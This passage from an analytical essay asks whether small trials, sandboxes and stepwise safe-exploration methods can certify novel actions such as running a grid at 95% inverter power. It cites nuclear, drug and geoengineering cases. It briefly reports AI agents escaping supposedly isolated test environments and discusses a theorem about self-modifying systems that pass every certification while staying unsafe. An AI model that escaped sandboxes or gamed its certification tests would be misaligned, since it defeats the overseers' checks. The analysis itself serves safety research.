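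The scenes were new mainly to the controller. The team chose toys and objects absent from the controller's training data, but Veo had been trained on an enormous collection of ordinary videos, which probably included plenty of teacups and soft toys. The simulator therefore had to combine familiar objects with a familiar robot. Each episode lasted only eight seconds. The simulator simulated contact between the robot and small objects poorly, and occasionally made an object appear from nowhere.

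An engineer choosing between two controllers needs only a correct ranking, but the gatekeeper needs accurate probabilities because its specification sets a limit on the actual probability of harm. A simulator could rank every plan correctly and still estimate the risk of a blackout at one in 10,000 when it is really one in 100.

### Validation for the intended use

Policy specialists have started to treat the accuracy of world models as a separate subject. In July 2026, Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* took up a proposal from a Stanford policy brief that overseers should check the simulated environment itself, as well as what an AI generates and what it may do. An error in a shared world model can spread to every system that developers train or certify with it. Before deploying such a system, deployers should therefore validate the world model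 for its intended use and measure how safely the system performs at the edge of the conditions it can handle.

Google DeepMind's team could meet much of this standard by building the edited scenes on a real table, but the operator cannot do the same with a national grid at 95%. Stanford Law School asks what real-world evidence would be enough but does not answer, and it accepts that the science of evaluating world models is incomplete.

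### Three kinds of novelty

An action can be novel in at least three ways. It can combine familiar parts in a new arrangement, take a familiar quantity beyond its recorded range, or set off a mechanism that had no noticeable effect in the data.

The evidence that learned models work outside their data is strongest for new combinations of familiar elements. Varied training data helped with routes, videos and robots. Applying what was learned about storms in one ocean to another arguably counts too, since the models had data on strong storms and on both oceans, but not on the two together. But one in ten of Kang and colleagues' best videos of new arrangements looked wrong, which is far below the reliability a grid needs.

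Controlled experiments suggest that learned world models extrapolate poorly to larger magnitudes. Models that had done very well on slower balls and weaker storms failed on faster balls and stronger storms. These models had no physical laws built in, so the results don't rule out extrapolating with equations that engineers have good reason to trust.

Learned world models have been tested least on mechanisms absent from their training data. Sun and colleagues came closest to such a test. They found that training on cyclones outside the tropics did little to help their model predict strong tropical ones, but the training data still included weak tropical cyclones, which work in much the same way. A harder test would remove every tropical cyclone from the training data. There is little reason to expect a model to predict a process that had no effect on its data.

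The 95% plan might involve all three. Its inverters, batteries and power lines are familiar, but their arrangement is new and the share of inverters is higher than any on record. If inverters also disturb one another, as in the invented model B, the operator could not tell from the recordings that a new mechanism was about to matter.

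## Can a sandbox or small trial stand in for the full-scale action?

An experiment can show what happens when inverters supply 95% of a grid's power, which recordings from a grid that has never gone above 70% can't. Engineers could run the trial island at 95% and see within days whether the frequency behaves as the world model predicts. If the island behaved exactly like the country, the national plan would no longer be novel by the time anyone carried it out. But the island is only a stand-in, and the trial doesn't measure how closely its behavior matches the country's.

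A sandbox keeps people safe by being small, short and closed off, but each of these limits can hide a danger. Some effects appear only at scale. In a large grid, for example, power can surge back and forth between distant regions, but an island is too small for this to happen. Other effects take longer than the trial, such as the wear on batteries after five years of hard use. People and systems outside the sandbox may also react to the full-scale action but ignore the trial. A manufacturer might redesign its car chargers for a permanent change in national prices, but not for three months of cheap afternoon electricity on one island.

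Testers may also wrongly assume that the sandbox is isolated. In 2026, several AI developers reported that their agents had reached real systems from tests that were supposed to be isolated, so isolation also needs to be validated.

### Matching the ratios that matter

Engineers have good methods for learning about large things from small ones. The classic example is the wind tunnel. Suppose the air resistance F on an aircraft depends only on its speed V, its length L, and the density ρ and viscosity μ of the air. These five quantities involve three basic units, for mass, length and time. A standard theorem, named after the physicist Edgar Buckingham, implies that any physical law connecting them reduces to a relation between 5 − 3 = 2 ratios without units:

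- F/(ρV²L²), a measure of drag that doesn't depend on size
- ρVL/μ, the Reynolds number, which compares the momentum of the air with its viscosity

If a model has the same shape and the same Reynolds number as the aircraft, it must also have the same drag ratio. Engineers can then measure the force on the model and calculate the force on the aircraft.

To match the Reynolds number of an aircraft landing at 80 metres per second, engineers can test a one-tenth model at the same speed in a wind tunnel pressurised until the air is ten times as dense. Raising the airspeed to 800 metres per second in normal air would also match the Reynolds number, but it would give badly wrong results, because that is more than twice the speed of sound and air flows quite differently when it compresses.

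The theorem can't reveal this mistake because it works only with the quantities on the list, and the speed of sound was not on it. Adding it produces a third ratio, the Mach number, which the model must also match. Someone who had never heard of compressibility could do all the arithmetic correctly, run the tunnel at 800 metres per second and scale up the wrong force. So a small trial is informative only if the engineers already have a theory of which quantities matter.

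Sometimes no small model can match every ratio. The waves a ship makes depend on V²/(gL), where V is the ship's speed, L is its length and g is the strength of gravity, while friction with the water depends on the Reynolds number. For a model 1/25 the length of the ship, matching the waves requires a fifth of the ship's speed, but matching the friction in the same water requires 25 times its speed. Naval engineers tow the model at the lower speed and calculate the friction separately from other experiments. This works because they know from long experience that the two effects are roughly independent.

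### Castle Bravo

A 1954 nuclear test shows what can happen when the list is incomplete. On 1 March, the United States detonated Bravo, a hydrogen device and the first in its Castle series, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons of TNT, but the device produced 15. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited atolls within hours. *Castle Bravo*, an official history by Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), reports that about 665 islanders received too much radiation.

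The usual explanation is that the designers left a reaction out of their model. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and they supposedly counted on lithium-6 and overlooked what lithium-7 would add. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) questions the safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, and uses the story as an example of incomplete modelling.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say this explanation is false. They work at Los Alamos, where the device was designed. They agree that the designers treated lithium-7 very crudely, and that the estimate of how readily it produces more fuel rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But when they recalculated the explosion with modern computer codes, reactions in lithium-7 did not add much to the yield. Colleagues at Livermore, the other American laboratory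 that designs nuclear weapons, got similar results with their own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and think the real reason may never be fully understood. Their paper omits the details of the calculations, so outsiders can't easily check the result, but it is the best evidence available.

If they are right, people blamed the wrong omission for decades. The mistake was natural because the lithium-7 figure was wrong, and correcting it moved the prediction in the right direction. After a surprise on the island, the grid operator could likewise correct a faulty equation and blame it for the surprise, even though it had little to do with it.

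The designers knew the high yield was possible. Kunkle and Ristvet report that eleven days before the test, the designers sent a message giving 15 megatons as an upper limit that was "not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". The organisers based precautions for people on the maximum yield and precautions for equipment on the most probable one. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, allowed for even more than 15 megatons when he set the safe distance for aircraft, which may have saved lives. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI want world models to make predictions of this kind, vague enough to include the truth.

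The fallout forecast had no such margin. Months before the test, scientists had scaled up the fallout pattern of a 1.1-kiloton explosion in Nevada to the expected yields. After the test, others scaled it to Bravo's actual yield of 15,000 kilotons, using the rule that distances grow with the cube root of the energy. This multiplied the distances by about 24. Even with the correct yield, the scaled map showed the inhabited atolls well away from the dangerous fallout.

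The cube-root rule works well for blast, but the atmosphere doesn't scale with the bomb's yield. A one-kiloton cloud stays fairly low, whereas most of Bravo's radioactive material rose into the stratosphere, and some of it came down on the atolls. Kunkle and Ristvet also point to the complicated Pacific winds and to the difference between dry desert soil and wet coral. The planners had recognized most of these problems and put little trust in the scaled map.

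The planners of the Castle tests seem to have trusted a full-scale test more. In 1952, a device called Mike exploded at a nearby atoll with a yield of 10.4 megatons. Nobody knew what the fallout would be like, so the organisers had moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. The measured fallout was puzzlingly small, and most of the debris seemed to have dispersed into the uppermost atmosphere. Partly for this reason, and partly to save money, the planners decided they could run the Castle tests without evacuating the atolls nearby. The forecast for the Bravo test then didn't account enough for fallout from the stratosphere.

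A better prediction of the yield would not have protected the islanders. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that fallout would have reached them even at the design yield, because the height and shape of such a cloud don't depend strongly on the size of the explosion. The cloud from Union, a later 7-megaton test, was 45 miles wide after ten minutes, similar to Bravo's. A world model could have predicted the explosion accurately and still failed to predict the fallout that reached people downwind.

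### A drug that was safe in monkeys

Medicine also tests treatments in stages, from cells to animals to people. In March 2006, a private research unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave six healthy men the first human doses of TGN1412, an experimental antibody treatment for leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. Within hours, the men's immune systems released a flood of signalling proteins, called a cytokine storm. *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested* (Day, 2006) reports that all six suffered multiorgan failure and that the trial almost killed them.

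The men received 0.1 milligrams of the drug per kilogram of body weight. Laboratory work after the trial showed that this was close to the dose at which the drug stimulates the human immune system most strongly. It had looked extremely cautious because monkeys had received up to 500 times as much, 50 milligrams per kilogram, without detectable harm.

Scaling the dose by body weight was a mistake. In slides on the European Medicines Agency's website, Sims instead bases the dose on the share of the drug's targets in the body that it would occupy. A dose of about 0.001 milligrams per kilogram would occupy roughly 10% of them. By this measure, the men received 100 times a cautious first dose.

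A better measure of dose still wouldn't have made the monkeys a good model. The drug acts on CD28, a protein on the surface of immune cells called T cells. According to *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies*, the part of CD28 outside the cell is identical in humans and in the 25 monkeys whose genes the researchers sequenced, and the drug bound to the cells of both in much the same way. Checking for these similarities would be natural, but it would not have revealed that the monkey cells lacked the calcium response the drug set off in human cells.

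*TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* offers a likely reason. The human response came mainly from effector memory cells, a kind of T cell that forms after infections. In macaques, a major group of T cells loses CD28, the drug's target, when they become effector memory cells. This explanation may be incomplete, because *Living in LALA land?*, a later review of antibody design, argues that researchers underestimated the role of another part of the antibody.

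The animals and cells in the other tests failed to react for different reasons. Laboratory rodents live in very clean conditions, which makes them convenient to experiment on. Without infections, though, they never develop effector memory cells, the cells that would do the damage. Researchers had also tested the drug on human blood cells, which were the right kind, but those cells didn't react while the drug was in solution. After the disaster, investigators produced the reaction by fixing the drug to a plastic surface, which presented it to the cells differently.

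An assessor who saw passing results from tests in rodents, monkeys and human cells might reasonably have treated them as three independent pieces of evidence. But all three tests missed the same danger, each for a different reason.

The trial also moved too quickly. Eight volunteers, two of whom received a placebo, started their infusions ten minutes apart. The first sign of trouble, headaches, began 50 to 90 minutes after an infusion, by which time most of the others had already had theirs. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that an official expert group later recommended giving the first dose of such a drug to one person and waiting long enough for any reaction to develop. That would probably have spared five of the six men who received the drug, but not the first, because nothing in the earlier tests suggested that he was in danger.

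### Can anyone test geoengineering on a small scale?

Some interventions are so large that researchers disagree about whether a small trial is possible. One proposal for slowing global warming is to spray sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it would form droplets that reflect sunlight, as happens after a large volcanic eruption. In 2010, three climate scientists and a philosopher argued that nobody could test this without in effect doing it.

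Their first reason was that a small trial would not show how large the droplets would grow in a full-scale scheme. Spraying a little sulphur into clean air would show how droplets form in the first minutes or hours. But a working scheme would keep spraying into air already full of droplets, and theory suggests the existing ones would grow. Larger droplets cool the Earth less, so the scheme would need more sulphur. To see how much more, researchers would need an established cloud, which winds would spread around the world.

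They also argued that the weather would hide the effect of a small test. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by about half a degree. Eruptions in 2008 and 2009 released around 2 million tonnes each, and nobody could distinguish their effect from ordinary variation. A test would therefore have to be large and last about a decade. At that size, it might weaken the summer rains on which more than 2 billion people in Africa and Asia depend. Confining it to the Arctic wouldn't help much, because the cooling would reach as far south as 30 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Cairo.

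MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, replied by calculating what smaller tests could measure. They varied the strength of sunlight in a climate model as a substitute for any method of dimming the sun. They proposed switching the dimming on and off every few years, because a regular pattern is easier to distinguish from natural variation than a small steady change.

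The error in the measured response, as a fraction of the response itself, is about

1/(s × u × √N).

Here u is the strength of the dimming in watts per square metre, N is the length of the test in years, and s measures how clearly the quantity stands out from natural variation. In their model, s is 0.83 for global temperature but only 0.27 for rainfall over India. With dimming of 1 watt per square metre, a bit over a quarter of what would offset a doubling of carbon dioxide, measuring the temperature response to within 25% would take about 20 years. Measuring the Indian rainfall response to within even 50% would take about 50 years. Halving the dimming would quadruple the length of either test.

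Ruling out the worst outcomes is quicker. A ten-year test at about 0.4 watts per square metre could show, with 90% confidence, that the warming or cooling over several decades would exceed the estimate by no more than 1.5 degrees. A test short of full deployment can therefore provide useful knowledge.

However, MacMynowski and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would miss some effects. The oceans respond slowly, so a test that switches every few years can never reveal an uncertainty that appears only over decades. A short test can also give misleading results for rainfall, because land cools faster than the sea and the monsoon depends on the temperature difference between them. In the model, Indian rainfall could change about seven times as much per degree of global cooling under a two-year cycle as in the long run. Researchers would therefore need the model to turn the test result into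 a forecast, even though the test was meant to check the model.

Scaling up the result of a small trial also requires the model. If a quarter of the dimming produces a quarter of the effect, a small test is as good as a large one apart from the noise. In the simulations, this was roughly true of average global temperature but much less true of local rainfall. Only about a third of the Earth had a rainfall response per watt to the weakest dimming that was within 25% of its response per watt to dimming four times as strong. All these figures come from climate models, which could share a mistake about how the real climate responds to stronger dimming.

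The two sides disagree less than the titles and slogans suggest. MacMynowski and colleagues answer the argument about noise fairly well, but they do not address the argument about droplet growth, which they treat as a separate question from how the climate responds to a given amount of dimming. Anyone who wanted to rely on a small test would need to answer both arguments.

### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

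The best case for small experiments also comes from nuclear weapons. The United States has not carried out a full nuclear test since 1992, yet the heads of its weapons laboratories report every year on whether the weapons remain safe and reliable. They rely on experiments that reproduce one part of an explosion at a time. Scientists use conventional explosives to compress substitute metals and photograph the result with powerful X-rays. They test small amounts of plutonium in arrangements that can't sustain a chain reaction, and heat tiny capsules of fusion fuel with lasers. Computer simulations then calculate how the parts would behave together.

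Bates and Chadwick describe a simple experiment of this kind that dates from the early 1950s. Scientists put a neutron source at the center of a sphere made of a single material, then measure what comes out with and without the sphere. The comparison isolates how neutrons interact with that material, and developers still use such measurements to validate their codes.

Like the gatekeeper, this approach combines well-tested parts into a prediction about a whole that nobody is allowed to try. Thousands of experts use it and have a strong reason to find mistakes, and many specialists consider it a success.

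But the nuclear weapons laboratories start from a much better position than the grid operator does. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests before it stopped, and the designs now in service descend from tested ones. The laboratories can check whether their simulations reproduce the results of those tests. After that, they mainly need to know whether a familiar design still works after its materials age or a factory replaces a part. They can also keep replacements as close as possible to the originals, so that they never need the model to predict far beyond what was tested.

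The 95% plan is closer to a laboratory trying to certify a completely new kind of weapon using codes that had only reproduced the behavior of old kinds. Experiments on the components would still help, but nobody would have seen all the components work together.

### What the island would and wouldn't show

The island trial can be much better than a simple imitation if engineers match the ratios that govern the grid's behaviour. Consider the first moments after a power station fails. Let P be the total power supplied, ΔP the amount lost, and E the energy stored in all the remaining heavy rotors. Before any inverter reacts, the frequency f falls at a rate of

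f × (ΔP/P) / (2 × E/P).

The size of the grid cancels out. The only ratios that matter are the share of supply lost and the number of seconds for which the rotors' energy could supply the whole grid.

Suppose the rotors in conventional stations store about five seconds' worth of those stations' output. When inverters provide 70% of the grid's supply, the rotors store enough energy to match the total supply for 1.5 seconds. At 95%, they store only enough for 0.25 seconds. If the country loses 2% of its supply, the frequency of a 50-hertz grid starts to fall at 0.33 hertz per second at 70% and at 2 hertz per second at 95%. At 95%, the inverters have about half a second to respond before the frequency drops by 1 hertz and the grid starts to disconnect customers.

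An island grid that uses 100 megawatts can reproduce this exactly. Engineers would run it with 0.25 seconds of stored energy and disconnect 2 megawatts, the same proportion as the 800 out of 40,000 that the country might lose. The inverters would face the same fall in frequency and have the same half-second to respond. The recordings from 70% contain no similar event, so a pass would provide new evidence about the 95% plan.

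The trial could also distinguish between models A and B, which agree up to 70% but predict drops of 0.58 and nearly 2.4 hertz at 95%. Model B adds a disturbance between inverters. If that disturbance depends only on the inverters' share of supply, a single test on the island would be enough.

A trial on the island can mislead if the disturbance also depends on distance. Suppose it grows in proportion to the length of the grid, and the island is one-hundredth as long as the country. The extra drop would then be about 0.02 hertz on the island, compared with 1.8 hertz in the country. Engineers would measure a drop of 0.60 hertz where model A predicted 0.58, well within the predicted range, and record a pass.

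Distance could make the full-scale grid behave differently from the island. If a change in frequency takes a second to cross the country, inverters in the south will react before it reaches those in the far north, and the two groups may end up working against each other. On the island, a change reaches every inverter almost at once. Engineers can and should imitate long power lines with coils and capacitors, but to do so they have to know that length matters, just as a wind-tunnel engineer has to know that the speed of sound matters.

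Some gaps are easier to see in advance. A three-month trial would probably miss the worst week of a cold, windless winter, and new batteries would not behave like old ones. Manufacturers might update the inverters' software after the trial ended. The island would have no power lines to neighbouring countries, whose own grids would respond to a disturbance, and no traders looking for ways to profit from patterns in the controller's behaviour. Nobody would have much reason to attack the island's grid. The operator can list these gaps and look for other evidence on each, which the planners of the London drug trial could not do for effector memory cells.

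The operator would therefore learn more from a failed trial than from a successful one. If the frequency on the island left its predicted range, something in the model would be wrong, or the island would have a peculiarity the model should have included. Either way, the operator would have good reason not to go ahead. A success would support the plan only to the extent that someone could explain why the island's size, length and isolation make no difference.

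The operator could learn more from the trials by using islands of different sizes. In the example where the disturbance grows with distance, grids one-hundredth, one-thirtieth and one-tenth as long as the country would show extra drops of about 0.02, 0.06 and 0.18 hertz. Each drop might pass on its own, but together they would lie on a straight line that reaches 1.8 hertz at the length of the whole country, so the engineers would see the problem before causing a blackout. This method wouldn't catch an effect that begins abruptly at a size between those of the largest island and the mainland.

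## Can the permitted scope be widened one safe step at a time?

Even if we go from 70% to 95% in small steps, a clean record at 70% doesn't by itself justify the step to 75%, because the step changes the conditions. Researchers in safe optimisation connect one level to the next by assuming that safety changes gradually, so that a grid with a large safety margin at 70% can't be close to collapse at 71%. Once they set a numerical limit on how fast safety can change, they can calculate how far each successful test allows the next one to go.

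### How SafeOpt works outwards from safe ground

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm for finding a good option when even one bad trial is unacceptable. One intended application was electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries. Therapists can choose among many settings but don't know in advance which ones are painful. Similar settings tend to have similar effects, so therapists can start with a setting they know to be safe and gradually try settings further from it.

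Let f(x) be the unknown score of setting x, which is safe if f(x) is at least some threshold h. The procedure is:

1. People supply at least one setting they know to be safe, and a number L, the most by which the score can change per unit of distance between settings.
2. From the noisy measurements so far, the algorithm calculates a range for each setting's score. Call the bottom of the range ℓ(x).
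3. The algorithm certifies a new setting x′ if some certified setting x satisfies ℓ(x) − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ h. Even if the score fell as fast as L allows all the way to x′, it would still reach the threshold.
4. The algorithm picks out the certified settings that might be the best, and those whose results might enlarge the certified set. It tests whichever of these it is least certain about.
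5. It updates the ranges with the result and certifies again.

Mathematicians call a function with such a limit on its steepness Lipschitz continuous. Sui and colleagues prove that if L is right and a few other assumptions hold, SafeOpt will, with high probability, never test an unsafe setting. It will also eventually find a setting nearly as good as the best it can safely reach. They ran it on film ratings and on recordings of rats' muscle responses to spinal stimulation. SafeOpt very rarely chose an option below the threshold, while a standard algorithm without a safety rule soon chose one.

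### From 70% to 97% in two measurements

For the grid, let the score be a safety margin in invented units, with a blackout if it falls below zero. Engineers measure a margin of 10 at 70% and assume that it changes by at most 0.5 units per percentage point. At a higher share s, the margin is then at least

10 − 0.5 × (s − 70),

which reaches zero at 90%. The rule therefore certifies every share up to 90%.

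The operator tests at 85%, where the rule guarantees a margin of at least 2.5, and finds a margin of 6. Repeating the calculation from this point gives a guaranteed margin of 6 − 0.5 × (s − 85), which reaches zero at 97%. The 95% plan now has a certificate, although the grid has never run above 85%.

The certified limit rose only because the result was better than the worst case. If engineers had found a margin of 2.5 at 85%, the limit would have stayed at 90%. Measurement error also shortens the steps. If the instruments could be wrong by up to one unit, engineers could certify shares up to 88% after the first measurement and up to 95% after the second, with nothing to spare.

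This takes far less time than counting clean years, which would require thousands of them and still provide no evidence about untested conditions. The time saved depends entirely on the figure of 0.5.

### A threshold at 92%

Suppose that at very high shares the inverters begin to amplify one another's oscillations. The margin falls gently to 4.4 at 91%, then drops to −5 at 92%. The certificate covering shares up to 97% is therefore false, and the 95% plan causes a blackout. Yet both tests passed and both measurements were accurate. Between the two measurements, the margin fell by only about 0.27 units per percentage point, roughly half the assumed limit.

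Testing closer to the threshold could make the operator more confident in the false certificate. In a test at 91%, the operator would measure the margin of 4.4 and extend the certificate to almost 100%. The operator would then first learn of the problem from the blackout, unless a test happened to fall in the first half-point of the plunge.

The plunge violates the assumption, so it doesn't reveal an error in the mathematics. The margin falls by 9.4 units between 91% and 92%, so the right value of L was at least 9.4. With that value, the measurement at 70% would have certified shares only up to about 71%. The operator would have needed about 29 tests to reach 91%, which at three months per test would have taken more than seven years. The rule would then have stopped the expansion just short of the blackout. But to choose 9.4, someone would already have had to suspect that the threshold existed.

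This problem can also arise when a curve steepens gradually. Under the invented model B, where the grid starts to disconnect customers after a drop of 1 hertz, tests at 80% and 85% would show drops of 0.58 and 0.73 hertz, an increase of about 0.03 per point. An operator who assumed the curve gets no steeper than that would certify shares up to about 93%, and one who doubled the figure as a precaution would still certify 89%. Both limits are too high, because the drop reaches 1 hertz at 88.6%.

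### Where does the limit on steepness come from?

SafeOpt in its original form needs a second smoothness assumption, a bound on the unknown function's norm, which is, roughly speaking, larger for functions that vary more sharply. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody currently knows how to derive such a bound from the kind of knowledge engineers have. As far as they could tell, everyone who had used SafeOpt in practice had replaced the theoretically correct uncertainty range with a rule of thumb, so the guarantee no longer holds.

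They measured the consequences on 100 invented functions with 10,000 runs each:

| Version | Runs with an unsafe test, on average | On the worst function | Runs that never got started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule of thumb | 4% | 29% | 2% |
| Norm set to a quarter of its true value | 0.9% | 13% | 3% |
| True norm | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| Norm set to twice its true value | 0 | 0 | 68% |
| Limit on steepness only | 0 | 0 | 0.02% |

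So guessing too low is dangerous, and guessing too high often prevents any exploration. The last row is Fiedler and colleagues' own algorithm, which bases safety only on L and a limit on measurement error, as the grid calculation did. If both limits are right, every test is certain to be safe. They prefer L because engineers can interpret it as a system's sensitivity to changes, and control engineers have long worked with such limits.

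That is a real improvement, but the experiments gave the algorithm a limit calculated from the true function, plus 10%, and the operator doesn't know the true function. Fiedler and colleagues also reject estimating L from tests when every test has to be safe, because the tests used for the estimate would already need to be safe. For example, the operator would have to test at 92% to find out how steep the margin is there.

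Later work has concentrated on the norm. *PACSBO* (2024) does not require users to know a bound on it in advance. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that algorithms relying on such a bound cannot currently ensure safety in practice. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the norm from data, deliberately erring high, and proves safety for the resulting algorithm. Users no longer have to guess the bound, but any estimate from data below 91% still needs an assumption about how the function behaves above 91%.

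Theory can sometimes supply the missing number. From the formula for how fast the frequency falls after a power station fails, an engineer can calculate that one more percentage point of inverters raises this rate by 36 times as much at 95% as at 70%. SafeOpt works with any measure of distance, so the engineer could measure the distance between two inverter levels by the change in this rate instead of by percentage points. The steps would then shrink as the level approached 95%, and the certificate would be about as trustworthy as the formula. Engineers have no comparably trustworthy formula for how hundreds of thousands of control programs interact.

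### Plans that no sequence of steps can reach

Even with the right value of L, staged testing cannot reach some safe plans. Suppose the grid is unstable between 80% and 88%, because the remaining rotors and the inverters' controls work against each other, but stable again at 95%, where few rotors are left. Tests that start at 70% can approach 80% but go no further. Sui and colleagues define the reachable set as everything that repeated use of the rule could certify. They point out that an algorithm cannot certify anything outside this set if it learns the scores only to within a fixed error. They therefore judge SafeOpt against the best option in this set, which may be much worse than the best option overall.

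The operator may be able to get around this problem. If new inverter software removed the instability, the operator could install it at 70% and then raise the share. Engineers also take large turbines quickly through speeds at which the turbines would shake dangerously if held there. But they do this because they know from theory and long experience how the turbines will behave at higher speeds.

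SafeOpt also assumes that a test leaves the system as it was. Sui and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Moldovan and Abbeel, who studied systems that actions can change and required that the system could recover from any state it visited. That problem is harder, and sometimes no plan meets the requirement. On the grid, switching gas-fired power stations off for an afternoon fits SafeOpt's assumption, but demolishing them doesn't, because the operator can't return to 70% if the result is bad.

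Other actions have no small version. A country's grid, for example, is either connected to its neighbour's or not. Engineers can first reduce the power flowing across the link to zero, but the neighbour's rotors keep steadying the frequency until the switch is opened. Starting small is even less useful when releasing an organism that spreads by itself, because a small release can grow into a large one. Since the first step in such cases is already the whole action, its certificate has to rest on something other than success at a smaller scale.

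### Permission that expires

If an action can't be made smaller, the operator can sometimes make it shorter, for example by opening the link for ten minutes on a mild day and then closing it. Dalrymple's earlier plan uses the same idea, with controllers that each run for a week. At the end of the week, engineers would measure the grid's state, correct the world model if necessary, and ask for a new proof. An alarm could end the controller's run early.

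Certifying safety weekly instead of yearly doesn't relax the accuracy required of the world model. To keep the yearly probability of a blackout at one in 10,000, each of the 52 weekly certificates has to keep the probability for its week at about one in 520,000. The weekly proof covers only 604,800 one-second steps instead of 31.5 million, but because the limit is also tighter, the world model's allowable error rate per step is still about three in a trillion. Weekly certificates help because each proof starts from a measured state instead of one predicted a year ahead, and mistakes found during the year can be corrected before it ends.

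Blackouts develop in seconds, so a weekly review can't prevent one that starts between reviews. Slow damage can also pass every review. If each week's plan reduces battery capacity by 0.5%, and the specification allows that much, the batteries lose about a quarter of their capacity in a year. The specification would also need a limit on cumulative wear.

Letting the permission expire is also an action that has to be safe, because the operator can't simply turn off a grid that is running at 95%. Each weekly proof would therefore need to show that the backup controller can take over at the end of the week and return the grid to 70%. This gets harder with time, as the owners of idle gas power stations dismiss staff and sell equipment. After two years of renewals, it might no longer be practical to return to 70%, even though the permission still expires every week.

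### Leaving every first time to people

The methods so far rely on people to decide what counts as a safe step. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, instead describe an AI agent that is itself wary of anything unprecedented. The agent keeps updating the probabilities of many possible world models by Bayes' rule. At each step, it selects the most probable models, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 99%. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

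The agent can also defer to a mentor, either a human or a controller that people already trust. It is more likely to defer when the mentor seems able to earn much more reward than the agent's own cautious plan would, and it always defers when every plan's worst-case reward is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and its probability of asking for help approaches zero.

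Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a nationwide blackout. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, over its whole lifetime, is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w.

Here w is the probability the agent initially assigns to a pessimistic model that matches the real world exactly until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. If w is one in a million, 99% safety requires a β of 0.99999999.

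The theorem has several conditions:

- The true world is among the models the agent considers.
- The agent considers every world model that a computer can run within certain limits on time and memory, and a computer can recognise E within slightly tighter limits. This ensures that the pessimistic model is on the list.
- The rewards that the agent really receives never fall below some positive minimum, so permanent zero is worse than anything that actually happens.
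- β is close enough to one for the event in question.

The proof relies on the fact that the pessimistic model and the true one make identical predictions until E happens, so no evidence before then can lower the probability of one relative to the other. This stopped the operator from choosing between models A and B, but here it is useful because the agent keeps taking the pessimistic model seriously, and so avoids E or leaves the decision to the mentor. Nobody has to describe E to the agent or even think of it in advance.

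However, the theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so it makes novel successes as unlikely as novel disasters. Let E be the event "inverters supply more than 70% of the grid's power". A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause E, no matter how safe it is or how much money it would save.

This still leaves room for superhuman performance under familiar conditions. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which a mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a coin, although heads always earns more. The agent learns to choose heads more often than the mentor, whatever the value of β. They also informally expect that a 99% pessimistic agent would exploit many reliable patterns that people overlook. On the grid, such an agent might run the ordinary weekday with 60% from inverters much better than any engineer.

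Every moment is unprecedented in a trivial sense, since no earlier one had the same date and weather. The agent can still act because a fixed β guards only against events whose pessimistic model has enough weight. If the agent gives simpler models more weight, as such agents usually do, it guards best against events with short descriptions. Guarding against a disaster with a complicated description, such as a particular combination of demand, faults and software versions, might require a β so close to one that the agent would leave many decisions to the mentor.

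The mentor can widen the agent's scope by taking each new step first. If engineers run the grid at 75% themselves, "more than 70%" is no longer unprecedented, so the theorem no longer protects against it and the agent may exceed 70% on its own. This resembles staged testing with a person responsible for each new step, but it moves the risk to the person. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion about catastrophes requires trusting the mentor not to cause them, and the engineers have no more experience running the grid at 95% than the agent does.

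Similarly, the gatekeeper will block every plan for 95% if its set of world models includes one in which the grid collapses above 70%. The recordings contain no evidence for excluding that model.

The full agent is intractable to compute unless the set of models is very simple, and Cohen and Hutter offer it as an ideal for practical systems to approximate. Their performance results also hold only in the limit. No guarantee can limit how much an agent loses while learning in general environments, because some environments contain traps, which are mistakes the agent can't recover from.

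### Does a 2026 proof rule out staged certification?

In a June 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita makes the much stronger negative claim that a system can pass certification at every stage of its development and still be unsafe at every stage.

The construction uses an infinite list of possible inputs, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At stage t, the tester checks inputs 0 to t. The system behaves correctly on all of these and wrongly on every later input, so it scores 100%. Before the next test, it modifies itself to behave correctly on input t + 1 as well. A more general theorem covers any tester who checks a finite set of inputs at each stage and approves the system whenever it behaves correctly on all of them. For every such tester, some self-modifying system passes every test while violating the requirement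 at every stage.

As a warning about finite tests, this is right, and the grid with a threshold at 92% is a milder case of it. But several of the assumptions don't fit a world model of a grid:

- The system rewrites itself to stay ahead of the tests. Power lines don't, and a threshold at 92% stays at 92% while the tests approach it.
- The behaviour can be anything at all outside the tested inputs. SafeOpt's guarantee survives because it assumes a limit on how fast safety can change, which excludes such a system if the limit is correct.
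- The tester in this theorem sees only behaviour. The gatekeeper's verifier checks a proof about a plan, and engineers can read the equations behind it.
- The inputs never run out. The operator only needs shares up to 95% and a bounded range of weather and demand, although the combinations are far too numerous to test one by one.

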